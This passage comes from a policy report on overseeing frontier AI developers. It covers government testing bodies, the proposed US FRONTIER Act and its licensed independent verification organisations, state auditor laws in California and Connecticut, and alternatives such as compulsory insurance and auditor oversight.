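Regulatory capture is a risk for all three bodies because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Barring these people would deprive the agencies of their expertise. Burns's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is a better solution, since it ended his financial interest without losing his knowledge. His removal may discourage others from doing the same.

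Britain could create a new conflict by giving AISI a commercial role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British testing firms win business in a domestic market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would increase the supply of evaluators, which every government needs. But if AISI had helped build up a firm, it might hesitate to say that the firm's work was poor. They would leave certifying firms to a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, which would reduce the problem.

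Political direction has done more visible damage than capture so far, at least in the United States. Britain's system has the same weakness, because AISI belongs to a government department and a minister could tell it to stop publishing. In November 2026, though, Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter warning him about the risks of AI, and AISI will also publish proposed international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government also announced £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. But a future prime minister with different priorities could keep a similar letter private.

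The AI Office is harder to redirect quickly, because its powers and the companies' duties are set out in a law that no single government can change. But it is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry and must deal with an American government that defends its own companies. Its first decision on whether to fine an American developer will test its independence more than anything it has done so far.

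Congress could do more to protect CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the budget rules allow. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre quietly, but companies could still refuse its tests and officials could still ignore its results. A longer draft bill would authorise $100 million and let CAISI license private auditors. To prevent a repeat of June 2026, Congress would also have to require the centre to publish its main findings, except for details that would help an attacker.

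## Licensed private auditors: the FRONTIER Act and state laws

A government that lacks the staff to test AI models itself could license private organisations to do it. American lawmakers call these independent verification organisations, or IVOs. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, and Connecticut and California have passed laws that let the state approve IVOs.

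### How the model works

The government first decides what result it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and leaves the technical methods open. Private organisations then apply for licences as independent verification organisations (IVOs) and explain how they would check for that result. Each developer engages an IVO to examine its models and safety practices, report on whether they meet the government's goal and recommend changes. If an IVO does poor work or loses its independence, the government can withdraw its licence.

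The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes the model and describes its origins. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball argued for a version he called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

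Private verifiers may keep up with the technology better than an agency can. An IVO that invents a better test for biological dangers could start using it without waiting for a change in regulation. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes." But IVOs could also compete by being easy to pass, since a developer would prefer an IVO with a good reputation and low standards. Competition will therefore improve the tests only if being lenient loses an IVO more business than it wins.

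### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, and gives larger developers more duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

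The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as California does, but federal rules would also set minimum requirements for the framework. The bill provides for two kinds of outside checks.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
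| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who can do it | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the company | An IVO with a federal licence |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The bill does not say, but presumably the developer |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |
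| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to describe their tests and show that they have qualified staff and are independent of the AI industry. The official would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had found the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

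The IVO could demand access to any records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, including for models that the company used only internally. After receiving the IVO's report, the developer would have two weeks to explain how it would respond. The IVO would then have a week to say whether that response was good enough, and the government would get the IVO's opinion by the thirtieth day. These terms are much stronger than those METR and Apollo have at OpenAI, because the developer could not keep an unfavourable report from the government. The government could also read the unredacted version and review any redaction that seemed excessive.

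The bill does not itself require a developer to follow the IVO's advice, although later rules might. A company that answered every report on time but fixed nothing would probably not be fined for ignoring its IVO. If a model posed an imminent danger, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its training, internal use or release for up to 45 days. An IVO that found such a danger would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. Longer orders would need a formal finding, which the government would have to publish, apart from sensitive details. That would be an improvement on June 2026, when officials restricted Anthropic's models without a published test.

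Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, rising to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. In the release example at the start of the report, the company gained $0.8 billion by releasing its model too soon. At the maximum fine, a single violation would have to last 800 days to cancel that gain, or 80 days if the company was defying an emergency order. Anyone who deliberately defied an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty that a company cannot treat as a business expense.

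The definition of acceptable risk is a harder problem. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the comparison of society's benefits and harms in the release example. That model would fail, because it brought $1 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected harm. But suppose the IVO put the benefits at $4 billion, because users also gained from having the model early. The model would still fail at a 1% risk of a $500 billion disaster, but at a 0.7% risk the expected harm would be $3.5 billion and it would pass. Nobody can currently measure such a risk that precisely, so an IVO that wanted to keep its client could choose the lower figure with little fear of being proved wrong.

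The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Support for the bill and its prospects

The bill had six sponsors, three from each party. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Unsurprisingly, Fathom welcomed it. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, was not among them.

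Much of the dispute is about how the July version would limit state laws. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably still have brought its case over the Hugging Face breach. But if the Commerce Department neglected its new duties, states could not impose stronger rules of their own on those three subjects. They could only ask for the federal reports and then sue under the federal law.

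By early September, the House had sent the bill to two committees and taken no further action, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, the subject of METR's November study at Anthropic.

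The July bill expires with the current Congress in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Quick passage looks unlikely. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that neither a Republican state lawmaker from Utah nor the head of a privacy group expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

### What the states have done

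California's SB 813 became law, although AI Frontiers writes that it failed. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), shows that Governor Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) give the same date, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, announced the signing.

The confusion may come from how much the bill changed. In 2025 it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected certified developers from liability. By January 2026 the bill proposed a new state commission instead. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. The final law includes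 neither the presumption nor the commission.

| Law | What it does | Would the July FRONTIER Act override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Sets safety duties for frontier developers, in the same family as SB 53 | Yes, according to the summary from Trahan's office |
| Connecticut's pilot | Lets the consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates help companies in court | Probably not, if companies can choose whether to take part |
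| California SB 813 | Has a state agency set criteria for IVOs and designate them | Probably not, since no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity | Probably not, if its duties fall only on auditors |

In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, though Connecticut had enacted its pilot that spring. California's scheme is voluntary. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. An IVO can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

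Each designated IVO must report to the state every year on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report what it found at any particular company. The law could therefore help customers recognise a competent auditor, but not judge whether a model is safe. An earlier version also covered audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final definition covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 lets companies set their own danger thresholds, such an audit may show little more than that a company follows its own rules.

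AB 1405 complements SB 813, according to CIO Dive. A public registry would at least make it easier to find out who audits AI systems and what standards they claim to meet.

Other states are still deciding. Virginia has asked a commission to study IVOs. At the panel Keith covered, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that lawmakers in his state were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

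### Why banning payment for results is not enough

The rules for the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits and California's IVOs sensibly bar a developer from paying more for a better result, but the developer can usually hire someone else next time. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to file false reports even without a bonus for each one, because plants could stop using honest auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would also reduce the legal risk to careless IVOs. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO that had assessed it only over a death or serious injury caused by the IVO's deliberate misconduct. Even then, the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading the government but sets no fine for doing so, though general laws against false statements might apply.

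IVOs have this protection because a disaster could cost thousands of times what they earn, and few organisations would take the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty, and an IVO risks that only if someone notices its mistake.

### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. Insurers have a financial reason to assess risks carefully because they may have to pay if they underestimate them.

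In the release example, the company goes ahead because it can lose only $20 billion of a possible $500 billion. If the law required it to insure another $80 billion of damage, a fair premium at a 1% risk would be $0.8 billion, exactly what the company gained by releasing early. If it had to insure more than that, waiting would be the better choice.

This works only if the insurer knows the risk is about 1%. A car insurer can study millions of accidents, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale. If experts put the chance anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the fair premium could be anything from $80 million to $4 billion. A cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range or refuse to sell a policy. An insurer that badly wanted the business might charge near the bottom, and it could be decades before a disaster occurred and the insurer learned it had charged too little.

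Insurers also have limited money. An insurer with $10 billion of capital cannot lose $80 billion, so it has the same reason as the developer to ignore the worst outcomes. Regulators could make it hold more capital or share the risk with other insurers, but that would raise premiums. No policy could compensate people for a disaster that killed most of humanity.

Governments have had to intervene when private insurers could not cover rare disasters. Many American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay part of any future losses. Nuclear operators in the United States must buy insurance, but the law caps their total liability for an accident. A similar public guarantee for AI would make coverage available but give insurers less reason to be strict.

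Insurance looks more promising for smaller, more frequent harms, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. Insurers would see enough claims to learn which safeguards work. They could also require an audit as a condition of cover and choose the auditor themselves. The developer would then pay for the audit indirectly, but the auditor's next job would depend on an insurer that loses money if the audit is wrong.

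### A public body that assigns and pays

Another remedy is for a public body to assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a levy on the industry. A small levy should be enough. A very large developer, as the FRONTIER Act defines it, spends on average at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. A levy of 0.1% would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each, enough for six evaluators at a hypothetical cost of $500,000 each. The bill already requires large developers to pay fees for a public register, so adding a levy would not be a big change.

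Deciding who should assign the IVOs is harder. The Commerce Department is an uncomfortable choice while politicians can so easily interfere with its testing centre. Officials could assign a strict IVO to a company the White House disliked and a lenient one to companies it favours. Assigning IVOs at random would make this harder, but there are so few qualified evaluators that developers would soon know them all and could still offer them other work.

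As a partial substitute, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. If the official did this regularly and used a different IVO each time, the first IVO would have to expect that someone might repeat its work, as the auditors in the Gujarat experiment did. But the bill doesn't require these checks or say who would choose the second IVO.

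### Limits on dependence

A simpler rule would limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client. The Under Secretary could probably introduce this without a new law, because the bill already calls for rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest.

If no client could provide more than 15% of an IVO's income, each IVO would need at least seven clients. There may not be many more than seven developers of the required size, and several IVOs would be competing for them. An IVO could find other clients by testing AI systems for banks or hospitals, but that might distract it from frontier models. Large accounting firms could meet the limit easily because they already have thousands of clients, but a small specialist that knows far more about AI might have to turn work away.

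The limit would also have to cover benefits such as free computing, not only fees.

### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues favour an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board sets standards for the firms that audit American public companies, inspects some of their work and can fine or ban them. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the board works mainly by making bad audits more likely to be discovered.

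AI inspectors could check whether an IVO had run the tests it described or left a bad result out of its report, but it would be much harder for them to show that its estimate of a model's danger was too low. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against what standard. He represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, but he is right that an overseer needs a standard to enforce.

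Auditors may also try to find out what the overseer will look at. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that partly concerned its use of leaked information about the board's planned inspections. Such plans would be even harder to keep secret with only a handful of IVOs, because the inspectors and auditors would often know one another.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would both license and oversee the IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were. Its reports would be a useful outside check on the Commerce Department, but the office could only recommend changes.

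### Too few independent experts

IVOs would have to recruit from the same small pool as government testers, most of whom have worked for a frontier developer. If the government read the requirement of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" strictly, it could exclude many of the best candidates, and might even exclude METR because it accepts free computing. Under a loose reading, the government might license people who expect to return to a developer in a year or two.

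Reasonable rules can fall between those extremes. An IVO could hire a former OpenAI engineer, require her to sell her shares and keep her off OpenAI's assessments for two years. She could still use her experience to assess Google or Anthropic. The bill would leave most of these details to the Under Secretary but require IVOs to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

IVOs could also subcontract. An established audit firm might hold the licence and keep the records while a specialist nonprofit tested the models, though the nonprofit would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest. If the law made several very rich companies buy assessments every year, IVOs could offer steadier jobs than nonprofits that rely on donations can. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on work, so the field would have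 some time to recruit.

The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to a developer's staff, but it contains no protection for employees who speak frankly to them. The draft that preceded it included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Certification as a legal shield

The original version of SB 813 offered developers a legal advantage if they met an approved standard. Such an advantage gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and a developer that has done what independent experts asked arguably deserves some protection. But the protection also makes a lenient certificate more valuable.

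In the release example, the company normally waits if the risk is above 5%, because it could lose $20 billion. With complete immunity, it would profit from a release at any level of risk. If a certificate only halved its chance of having to pay, the 5% limit would rise to 10%. A liability shield therefore makes the public safer only if certification stops a larger number of dangerous releases than the fear of lawsuits did.

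California settled on a modest version, in which an audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. Connecticut's certificates also give companies only partial protection. The July FRONTIER Act offers developers no immunity. It would require the largest ones to hire an IVO, so no incentive to take part is needed.
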